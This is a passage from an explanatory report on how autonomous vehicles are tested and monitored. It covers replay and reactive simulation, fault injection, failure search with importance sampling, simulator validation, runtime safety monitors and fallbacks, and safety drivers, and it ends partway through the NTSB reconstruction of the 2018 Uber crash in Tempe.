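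Replay becomes misleading once the new version drives differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car passed the van at 30 mph with another car close behind, and the new version slows to 20. In the replay, the car behind repeats its recorded movements and hits the test car. A real driver would probably have braked, so the crash is a false alarm. Replay can also hide failures. If a cyclist in the recording waited for the car to turn, the cyclist will wait again, even if the new version turns so late that a real cyclist would already have set off.

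In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested replay on 2,636 scenarios from a large set of recorded drives. They gave the recorded car a different but feasible path, such as another turn or a lane change, while everyone else moved exactly as in the recording. The car collided with someone in 83% of the scenarios and came within half a second of a collision in 98%. The researchers had picked scenarios in which the others would need to react, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary drives. They show that replay is unsuitable for the close interactions that matter most for safety.

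The obvious remedy is to simulate road users who react. Some simulated drivers follow simple rules for keeping their distance, and others are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, as in *nuPlan-R* (2025). Researchers often score these networks by how closely their traffic resembles the recordings. Zhang and colleagues object that in a popular Waymo benchmark of this kind, the network also controls the test car, so it can coordinate all the vehicles and never has to respond to a surprise. Simulated drivers who react too well are also a problem, because one who always brakes in time would hide a dangerous lane change by the test car.

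The appearance of other road users in a simulator also matters, because an engineer could easily mistake a drawing error for a planning error. In experiments described in *RECAST* (2026), the same camera-based planner produced different outcomes depending on how the simulator drew another vehicle, even though the vehicle's size and starting movements did not change.

### Fault injection

In the tests so far, the car itself works properly. To see what happens when it doesn't, engineers deliberately add faults, a method called fault injection. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Its toolkit applies them to recorded data, for instance by adding a broken lens or dirt to a camera image, or by removing part of a lidar scan and adding fog.

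Faults inside the computer require a different method. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop test rig, in which real computing hardware runs the driving software in a simulated world. Engineers can delay the sensor data, tilt a sensor, or flip individual bits in the processors, then watch the error spread through later calculations. At 40 mph, a car whose sensor data arrive 200 milliseconds late has travelled about 3.6 metres further than its software assumes.

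Fault injection is the most direct way to check whether the car detects a fault and reaches a minimal risk condition. It can test only the faults that engineers thought to include, and a computer-generated smear on a lens may affect perception differently from real mud. It also doesn't show how often each fault occurs, so engineers have to learn that from component tests and vehicles in service.

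### Searching for failures

Randomly chosen scenarios are mostly uneventful. A search is more efficient because it uses the result of each run to choose the next. The computer scores each run by how close it came to a failure, for example by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian, and then creates variations on the most dangerous runs. Near misses are particularly useful starting points for these variations. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found many near misses in runs without a failure, and small changes turned many of them into failures.

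Adaptive stress testing goes further by training a second AI system to make the first one fail. Researchers developed the method for aircraft collision-avoidance software and had applied it to cars by 2018, but mostly with simple driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner of a commercial self-driving truck made by Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the second system adds errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. The errors come from a bell curve whose spread along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

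The second system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward:

- at each time step, log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability density of the error *a* that it added
- at the end, 0 if the truck crashed, or −*α* − *c* × *d* if it did not, where *d* is the smallest gap during the run and *α* and *c* are constants

The penalty at the end pushes it towards collisions, and the reward at each step towards errors that a real sensor could plausibly make. Warner and colleagues also tested a method that generates many sequences of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30%, trains a generative model on them and repeats the process.

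Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the generative method produced nine in 300. None of these results estimates how often the truck would crash on a road. The random sampling result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as one in 670 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced so many collisions because it found one pattern of errors and repeated variations of it, and those errors were far less probable than the ones the generative method found. The generative method's smaller set of failures may therefore be more useful. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, but Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

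The study shows that these methods work on software good enough to pass thousands of random tests. It covers one type of manoeuvre and one type of sensor error, and the researchers did not use a real truck to check any of the collisions. Torc funded the work and employs three of its authors.

### From simulated failures to a probability

A search deliberately oversamples danger, so the share of simulated runs that fail is much higher than the real failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure:

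*P* ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *F*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *N* is the number of simulations, the sum runs over every simulated scenario *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight is *p*(*x*), the probability of the scenario on real roads, divided by *q*(*x*), the probability that the tester sampled it.

Suppose that one real cut-in in 10,000 is tight, leaving a gap of less than 5 metres, and that a tester makes half of all simulated cut-ins tight. Of 1,000 simulations, 500 are tight and 40 of these end in a collision. None of the 500 ordinary ones does. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so

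*P* ≈ 40 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.000008

or eight collisions per million cut-ins. The unweighted failure rate was 4%, which is 5,000 times as high. Ordinary random sampling would have needed about five million runs to give an equally precise answer.

Testers have to estimate *p*(*x*), the probability of each scenario, by observing real traffic, because the simulator cannot supply it. If tight cut-ins are three times as common as testers believe, the true rate of collisions from them is also three times the estimate.

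The estimate is also correct on average only if the tester samples every kind of failure at least occasionally, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains. Even then, the estimate from a single set of runs can be badly wrong. Suppose one ordinary cut-in in 50,000 also ends in a collision, perhaps because the perception software misjudges an unusual trailer. The true rate is then 28 per million, but 500 ordinary runs have a 99% chance of including no such collision. If one did occur, its weight of almost 2 would raise the estimate to about 2,000 per million. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns of both unstable weights and missed kinds of failure.

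If a tester had missed the trailer, the usual 95% margin of error would be only 2.4 per million either way and would not reveal the omission. This is one reason it is hard to know how much confidence to place in an estimate from few simulations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tries to address this problem with stricter statistical bounds.

### Checking a simulator against the road

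All of these results depend on how closely the simulator matches reality. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that is more forgiving than reality creates false confidence by hiding failures, and one with unrealistic defects creates false alarms. To look for both problems, engineers run the same scenario in the simulator and with a real car. They can compare the sensor data, the car's response to identical steering and braking commands, its planned path, and whether it passes the test.

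A simulator that does well on one comparison may do badly on another. For example, it might produce excellent camera images but stop the car in too short a distance. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, and only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared whole test results for two driving systems, using a small car on indoor tracks. One was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands, and the other was a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar and then planned a path. Each drove in simulation, in reality and in two hybrid set-ups. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the car receives real sensor data with virtual objects added.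 The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Test | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator predicted failures of the single network near the bend that did not happen in reality, and it missed the network's real failures in the unfamiliar room. It also missed the modular system's failures, which came from perception. When the researchers gave that system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in reality as well as in simulation. On an easier layout, both systems passed every run in every set-up, so checking the simulator only on that layout would not have revealed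 these errors.

The numbers are small enough that a split as uneven as four and zero would occur about 8% of the time even if the modular system failed equally often in reality and in simulation. A toy-sized car with a game-engine simulator also poorly represents a robotaxi company's equipment. Still, some of the errors would be easy to make at any scale. The simulated car's left-turn radius was 45% smaller than the real car's, but its right turns were much more accurate, probably because someone had calibrated it on right turns.

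A high rate of agreement can be misleading too. If 98% of scenarios are easy passes, a simulator that passes everything will agree with reality 98% of the time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both simple and detailed simulators. The two kinds agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of these were passes. Both kinds reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and the simple simulators missed most of the failures that the detailed ones found.

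In a cut-in scenario, six searches for failures in a simple simulator, each with about 600 tests, found none that a detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found 129 failures on average with about half as many tests. Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and ran a scenario in the simple one only if agreement seemed likely. This raised the average to 177 in the same time. However, when they took a sample of tests that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a highway scenario. Failures were checked against the detailed simulator rather than real driving, so the true number missed could be higher or lower.

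### The developers' case and the scenarios nobody included

Developers rely heavily on simulation because a simulated wrong-way driver endangers nobody and engineers can repeat the encounter exactly after every software change. Road testing alone would also take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. Waymo (2026) says that its software has driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in simulation.

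Waymo's newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, also addresses the weaknesses of replay. It can start with a real event and generate new camera and lidar data as the situation develops differently. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes Waymo's claim that the simulator can explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet".

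When a model simulates an event that has never been recorded, engineers have no recording to compare it with. They could train a model without the recordings of some rare events, have it generate those events, and check whether the driving software gets the same result in the simulated and recorded versions. Matching results would be good evidence that the simulation is reliable for those events, but weaker evidence that it is reliable for other unusual events.

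A larger number of simulated miles does not solve this, because a pass rate describes only the situations in the test. If *c* is the share of real situations that the scenarios cover, then

P(failure) = *c* × *f*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *f*₂

where *f*₁ is the failure rate in the situations covered and *f*₂ the rate in all others. Suppose the scenarios cover 99.9% of what the car meets and it passes every one, so that *f*₁ is zero. If it fails in 5% of the remaining situations, it will fail once in every 20,000 situations overall. Another billion miles of the same scenarios would leave that number unchanged. Waymo had already announced its billions of virtual miles when its robotaxi lost track of the officer's signal in May 2026.

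An independent tester may also miss situations that the developer's own tests left out. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would let an assessor consult the developer's description of the system and the claims in its safety case when choosing scenarios for confirmatory tests under the UN rules. The description and safety case are a sensible place to start, but they are likely to omit the same situations.

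### Tracks, public roads and release in stages

On a test track, a real car has to brake for a dummy pedestrian that a moving platform pulls into its path. The test includes physical conditions that a simulator only approximates, such as worn tyres, low sun and the brakes' response time. Each run takes minutes to set up, so engineers can repeat only a small selection of their simulated scenarios. They learn most from those that the car barely passed in simulation and those on which two simulators disagreed. However, the dummy follows a programmed path, so it doesn't hesitate halfway across or turn back unexpectedly as a real pedestrian might.

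Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to people who behave unexpectedly. An employee sits behind the wheel, ready to take over, and any surprising event can become a new scenario for the simulator. But if the supervisor brakes for a pedestrian, nobody knows whether the car would have braked a moment later. Engineers can simulate the missing seconds, but the result depends on how they assume the pedestrian would have moved. The method also relies on the supervisor staying alert, which is difficult when the car rarely makes mistakes.

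The developer then removes the supervisor in stages. It might begin with trips for its own employees, admit the public in a few districts, and later add streets, hours and kinds of weather. At the seminar that Deshmukh and colleagues describe, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed argued that designing for every foreseeable condition in advance is impractical, and recommended expanding the operating domain gradually, with safeguards running in the vehicle. Staging also limits the number of people exposed to an undiscovered error, and it can reveal problems that no single test car would have, such as several robotaxis blocking the same street.

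A small early stage provides little evidence about rare failures. Fifty cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover about 208,000 miles in a month. If their software makes one dangerous mistake per million miles on average, the chance that one occurs in that month is only 19%. After a full year the chance is 92%, but the developer will probably have updated the software several times by then, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

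## Monitors inside the vehicle and the fallback they trigger

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical test, so the car has to detect them while it is driving. Runtime monitors check the driving system as it works and can trigger a fallback when something looks wrong. They are the only detection channel that can prevent a particular crash without a human's help. But a monitor has only a fraction of a second to react, and it often has little information that the driving system lacks.

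### From a signal to a fallback

A monitor might detect fogging on a forward camera's lens by measuring the fine detail in the image twenty times a second and converting it into a score between 0 and 1. In this example, a clean lens scores about 0.95, and the threshold is 0.8. One low score may only mean that the car has passed a blank wall, so the monitor waits for three in a row, called a persistence check, before alerting the driving system. The system then slows the car and relies more on lidar and radar. If the score stays low for several more seconds, the car pulls over. If it can no longer plan a reliable path, it stops where it is.

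The persistence check delays the response, because the third score arrives a tenth of a second after the first. A car at 40 mph travels 1.8 metres in that time. A longer wait removes more false alarms but leaves less room to brake. Uber's software was suppressing braking to avoid false alarms just before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Persistence checks work best against random errors. If every safe reading had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, three in a row would all do so only once in a million. But images taken 50 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause the next.

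### One component proposes and another checks

The software that plans a car's path is too complex for engineers to verify completely. In a design from the 1990s called the Simplex architecture, the complex component only proposes an action. A simpler checker decides whether the action is safe, and a basic backup controller takes over if it isn't. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, write the rule as

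*u* = *u*(proposed) if it is in the set of admissible actions, and *u*(safe) otherwise

where *u* is the command that the car carries out.

Checking a lane change is easier than planning one. The planner has to compare many paths for speed, comfort and legality, while the checker only has to work out whether one path brings the car too close to anything. A program that does only this check can be short enough for engineers to prove correct.

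The checker also has to intervene while the backup can still prevent a crash. If the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared, rejecting a path is too late once avoiding the crash requires braking at 7. A sound checker therefore accepts a proposed path only if the backup could still make the car safe after the next step along it.

Robotaxi companies use variations on this design. Zoox (2026) describes a layer that checks each planned trajectory for collisions, using its own perception and algorithms, and can intervene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies a generative model's trajectories. Waymo (2026) says it has this layer partly because a single network that turns pixels directly into steering commands can fail in ways that are hard to understand.

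Waymo's checker is itself based on AI, a significant departure from the original idea. The checker may recognise dangers that no short rule would cover, but engineers can't prove it correct as they could a small program. They need evidence from testing that it works, particularly when the planner fails.

### Time to collision

The simplest checkers use a formula such as time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), 30 metres behind a truck doing 10 metres per second, has a time to collision of 3 seconds. A monitor might raise an alarm whenever the figure falls below 2 seconds.

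The time-to-collision formula is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores what the other driver might do next. If one car follows another 5 metres behind, both travelling at 20 metres per second, their time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. But if the front car brakes hard, the one behind will almost certainly hit it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) deals with this problem by planning for a reasonable worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They began with five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited, and turned them into mathematics. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

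*d* = *vᵣρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*vᵣ* + *ρa*)²/2*b* − *v_f*²/2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- *vᵣ* and *v_f*: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- *ρ*: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*: the least it will brake afterwards
- *B*: the most the front car might brake

The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, then

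*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

or a gap of just over two seconds. Much of this distance comes from the assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car will. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8, 14 metres would be enough.

When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car has to make a "proper response". During the response time it may drive in any way that stays within the acceleration limit, and it must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule will never hit the car in front. When the gap first becomes unsafe, there is by definition just enough room left for the worst case, so the proper response avoids a collision until the gap is safe again, and the argument repeats. The rear car can calculate its limit for each nearby car separately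 and obey the strictest, so the check stays fast in heavy traffic.

Other researchers have built on the proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, argues that RSS is valuable mainly because it breaks safety down into concrete, checkable conditions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the car-following rule in a theorem-proving program, and monitors that check whether simulated cars move as the proof assumes.

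The guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 43-metre gap is 5 metres too short in the worst case, and the rear car hits it at about 14 mph. A wet road that reduces the rear car's braking has a similar effect. Assuming stronger braking by the front car would require a longer gap. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 68 metres, and a car that always left that much room would disrupt traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since someone has to decide how much bad driving by others a car should allow for.

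### Cross-checks between sensors and modules

RSS cannot help if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. One way to catch such errors is to compare the outputs of two parts of the system that should agree.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tried this on a real Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park, in *Connected Dependability Cage*. One neural network detected objects in camera images and another detected them in lidar data. A monitor compared the class, distance and size of each object, but only within a zone around the car. The size of the zone depended on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Without this restriction, disagreements about distant objects would have caused constant false alarms.

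The researchers attached a poster of a car to a box and placed it in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network found only a few scattered points and no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

A disagreement between two networks shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The full design therefore takes a majority vote among several networks, which is impossible with the two used in this test. A majority can still be wrong if the networks learned from similar data. The evaluation, which Aslam and colleagues describe as qualitative, consisted of two staged scenes. It did not compare the system with another monitor or measure rates of detection or false alarms. The test shows that a disagreement can trigger the brakes on a real car, but gives little evidence of how often the car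 would brake unnecessarily in traffic.

Some newer driving models produce a written explanation along with a path, which allows another kind of cross-check. If the explanation describes a lane change to the left but the path turns into the kerb, the mismatch suggests that something has gone wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model, in simulated scenes based on real drives.

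A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described the scene incorrectly. One referred to a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. The other 100 explanations were reliable, but 26 of them did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A perfect check for mismatches would therefore have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and flagged 19 safe ones. Yu and colleagues' automated monitors were less accurate, and they worked much better when given lane positions as well as the raw coordinates of the path. Without lane positions, a bend in the road can look like a lane change.

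### Detecting unfamiliar input

Learned components are most reliable on input that resembles their training data, so a monitor can also check for input that doesn't, which is called out-of-distribution detection. A common problem is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes but the correct answer for each input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a red light means the same thing at night, but a network trained on daytime pictures may not recognise it. A problem in the car, such as a blurred camera, may also cause the shift.

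Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show how gaps arise. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may have had too few pictures to learn from. The network might also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough pictures, because of how engineers set up the training. A monitor that compares new images with the training data has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign and some chance of catching the rare European one. It would probably miss the third sign, because that sign was in the training data.

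Many of these monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data. The monitor measures the difference between the original and the reconstruction, and a large difference suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, although they may all give the same wrong answer.

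In the second test by Aslam and colleagues, a person lay in the path of the Volkswagen. The training data included pedestrians but none lying down, so the monitor flagged an anomaly and the car made an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recording and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows how an alarm can help improve the software, but the second run used nearly the same scene as the recording, so it doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise people lying down in general.

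The main weakness of these monitors is that unfamiliar input is often harmless and familiar input can be dangerous. A parade float may pose no threat despite looking unlike anything in the training data, while an ordinary car that runs a red light looks like thousands of others.

### Why most alarms are false

Most sepsis alarms are false because sepsis is rare, and dangerous moments on the road are much rarer. Suppose that one check in 10,000 coincides with a real hazard, and that a monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe checks. A million checks would include 100 hazards, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 safe checks. The share of alarms that are real is

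99/(99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The example overstates how often hazards occur, which makes the monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be. At 20 checks a second, one hazard in 10,000 checks means a hazard about every eight minutes, far more often than a competent driver meets one. Even at that rate, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real.

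Whether a mostly false alarm is worth acting on depends on the response. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *G* the harm that the response prevents when it is, and *C* the harm it causes when it isn't, the response is worthwhile if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With *p* at 1%, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*. Easing off the accelerator for a second would often pass this test, but emergency braking on a busy motorway might not. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for mild responses than for drastic ones.

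### A learned collision monitor in simulation

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a car would crash within the next three seconds. The network takes in messages from the car's perception, prediction, planning and control software over the last five time steps, about a quarter of a second. It produces a score in 2.5 milliseconds.

Cheng and colleagues tested the network only in a simulator, on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario, six other vehicles cut in and braked on a highway, and in the other, five vehicles crossed or turned at an intersection. They compared the network with monitors based on time to collision, RSS and an autoencoder. They set each monitor's threshold on separate runs, aiming for false alarms in 5% of safe moments. In the table, a dangerous moment is one less than three seconds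 before a crash, and the numbers of runs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Monitor | Dangerous moments caught, highway | Dangerous moments caught, intersection | Crash runs with an alarm, intersection | Safe runs with an alarm, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35% | 99 of 99 | 33 of 33 |
| RSS | 0% | 2% | 32 of 99 | 8 of 33 |
| Autoencoder | 11% | 23% | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |
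| EvoEye | 49% | 65% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |

EvoEye was clearly the best at picking out dangerous moments. RSS may look worse than it is because it is designed to make a car brake early enough, but here it only raised alarms while Apollo drove.

The results for whole runs are less encouraging. Time to collision detected every crash at the intersection only because it raised an alarm in every run. EvoEye raised an alarm before all 25 crashes on the highway, but also in 42 of the 50 safe runs. Requiring three consecutive alarms reduced the number of safe runs with false alarms only to 39, which suggests that most of the false alarms were not momentary glitches.

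With a stricter threshold, which aimed for false alarms in 1% of safe moments, EvoEye worked better at the intersection. It raised an alarm in only four of the 33 safe runs, but it missed 35 of the 99 crashes. On the highway, it still raised an alarm in 30 of the 50 safe runs.

Real driving would be harder still, because the simulated runs were unusually dangerous. Moments just before a crash made up 4% of the highway test and 15% of the intersection test. EvoEye's false-alarm rate on the highway was about 7%, above the 5% target. If it performed equally well on a road where one moment in 10,000 came just before a crash, only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real.

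Cheng and colleagues also gave the network six more hours of simulation, focused on scenarios similar to those where it had made the most errors. This raised the share of dangerous moments it caught to 56% on the highway and 75% at the intersection. Extra simulation of random scenarios helped less at the intersection and not at all on the highway. The method is a promising way to find a monitor's weaknesses, but it can find only those that occur in the simulator.

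### Alarms that come too late

An accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late to act on. In the intersection test, warnings based on time to collision typically came 1.1 seconds before the crash. A car at 40 mph covers about 20 metres in that time and needs 23 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, even if the brakes act instantly. Braking would still make the impact much less severe. EvoEye's warnings typically came 2.8 seconds before the crash at the intersection and 4.2 seconds before it on the highway, but the highway figure is hard to interpret. EvoEye also raised alarms in most safe runs, so some of the early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

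Tsai and Hariri studied the effect of lateness in a simple highway simulator. They gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or drive too inefficiently to finish its trip within its fuel budget. They compared several monitors on 108 runs each.

| Monitor | Faults detected | Trips completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
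| Simplex checker for driving safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Collision-avoidance method (ORCA) | 0% | 40% |
| Checker for present violations of the trip's rules | 41% | 44% |
| Checker that predicts future violations | 59% | 73% |

The fourth monitor detected many faults but saved no trips on balance, because it usually reacted too late for the car to recover. The last monitor predicted the result of each command several steps ahead. Predicting one step ahead raised the success rate only to 52%, while predicting four steps ahead raised it to 72%, and further steps made almost no difference.

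Looking ahead also produced false alarms. On runs without faults, the checker rejected 8% of acceptable commands when it looked four steps ahead, as Tsai and Hariri recommend. At one command a second, that would mean an unnecessary intervention about every 12 seconds. The rate ranged from 1% to 11% depending on how far ahead the checker looked. It varied erratically, falling from 11% at six steps to 2% at eight, which suggests the researchers ran too few fault-free trips to measure it well.

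Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs that failed despite the predictive checker, 21 of them in dense traffic. The fallback started in all 30, but it could only slow the car and keep it in its lane. Nine of the failures involved a late or missed detection, so earlier alarms might have prevented some of those. Many of the others probably needed a more capable fallback.

### Slowing, pulling over and stopping

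A fallback should match what still works in the car. The design by Aslam and colleagues does this in steps. If one perception network disagrees with the rest, the car ignores it and keeps driving. If the scene is unfamiliar to all of them, the car switches to a simpler program that groups lidar points by distance and sorts the groups by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. If this is not enough, the car stops or a remote operator intervenes. In the car park, the researchers tested the emergency stop but not the switch to the simpler program.

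| Fallback | What the car still needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on at lower speed or without a suspect sensor | Enough perception for the reduced task | The fault may be worse than the monitor's estimate |
| Pulling over | Reliable perception, planning and steering, and a free space | The car may hit someone while it changes lanes or leaves the road |
| Stopping in the lane | Brakes and a rough idea of the path ahead | Other vehicles may hit it, or it may block an ambulance |
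| Emergency braking | Brakes | A vehicle behind may not stop in time |

Pulling over usually leaves the car in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but it requires the abilities most likely to have failed. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi misread a collision with a pedestrian and dragged her along the road while pulling over. If a car's perception of its surroundings is unreliable, stopping where it is may be safer, though this is a poor choice on a motorway or a railway crossing.

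Unnecessary emergency braking can be as dangerous as a missed hazard. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, one second apart, and a false alarm makes the front car brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 23 mph. The driver behind was following too closely, but many people do, and a careful human in front would not have braked.

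Stopping also does more harm when many robotaxis do it at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cuts.

### Blind spots that the monitor shares

A monitor that relies on the car's own perception software can easily inherit the errors it is meant to catch. EvoEye gets its data on other road users from Apollo's perception software. If Apollo fails to detect a pedestrian, that pedestrian is missing from EvoEye's data too, and the planned path may look safe. An RSS checker that uses the car's normal perception has the same problem, because its proof applies to the scene as the car perceived it, even if that perception was wrong.

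Separate perception, as in Zoox's design, reduces this risk but cannot remove it. Thick fog affects both cameras and lidar, and networks trained on similar recordings may misjudge the same unusual object. Two checks that tend to fail together catch fewer errors than their individual error rates would suggest. More independent systems also disagree more often about harmless things, which tends to cause more false alarms.

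A monitor may also check for the wrong thing. The driving-safety checkers in Tsai and Hariri's study detected none of the faulty commands because a car can enter a restricted area without coming close to anything. A collision checker would also miss a robotaxi driving into an empty closed lane.

These problems can combine, as they did when a Waymo robotaxi lost track of a police officer's stop signal in May 2026. A collision checker with the same blocked view might have found the path clear. The RSS rule about limited visibility could have made the car creep forward more slowly, but it would not have made it wait for the officer. A monitor would have needed to keep track of the signal better than the driving software did.

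## Safety drivers and remote assistance

People can catch errors that a car's driving software and its monitors both make, if they are paying attention and can act in time. For example, a person who had seen the officer's stop signal at the intersection described earlier would probably have remembered it after traffic hid the officer. Developers employ people in three roles that differ greatly in what they can do.

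| Role | Where the person is | What the person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | In the driver's seat | Watches the road and the system constantly, and takes over at once if necessary | The ADS until the takeover, then the safety driver |
| Remote assistant | Elsewhere, usually in an operations centre | Gives information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle | The ADS throughout |
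| Remote driver | Elsewhere | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | The remote driver, wholly or partly |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving vehicles, took its definitions of the two remote roles from SAE, as it explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

Most companies say their remote staff assist vehicles but do not drive them. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely. Tesla, however, wrote to Markey that its staff can, as a last resort, take control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but in February 2026 it said they had used it only in training.

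### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental ADS, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

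| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drove on |
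| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
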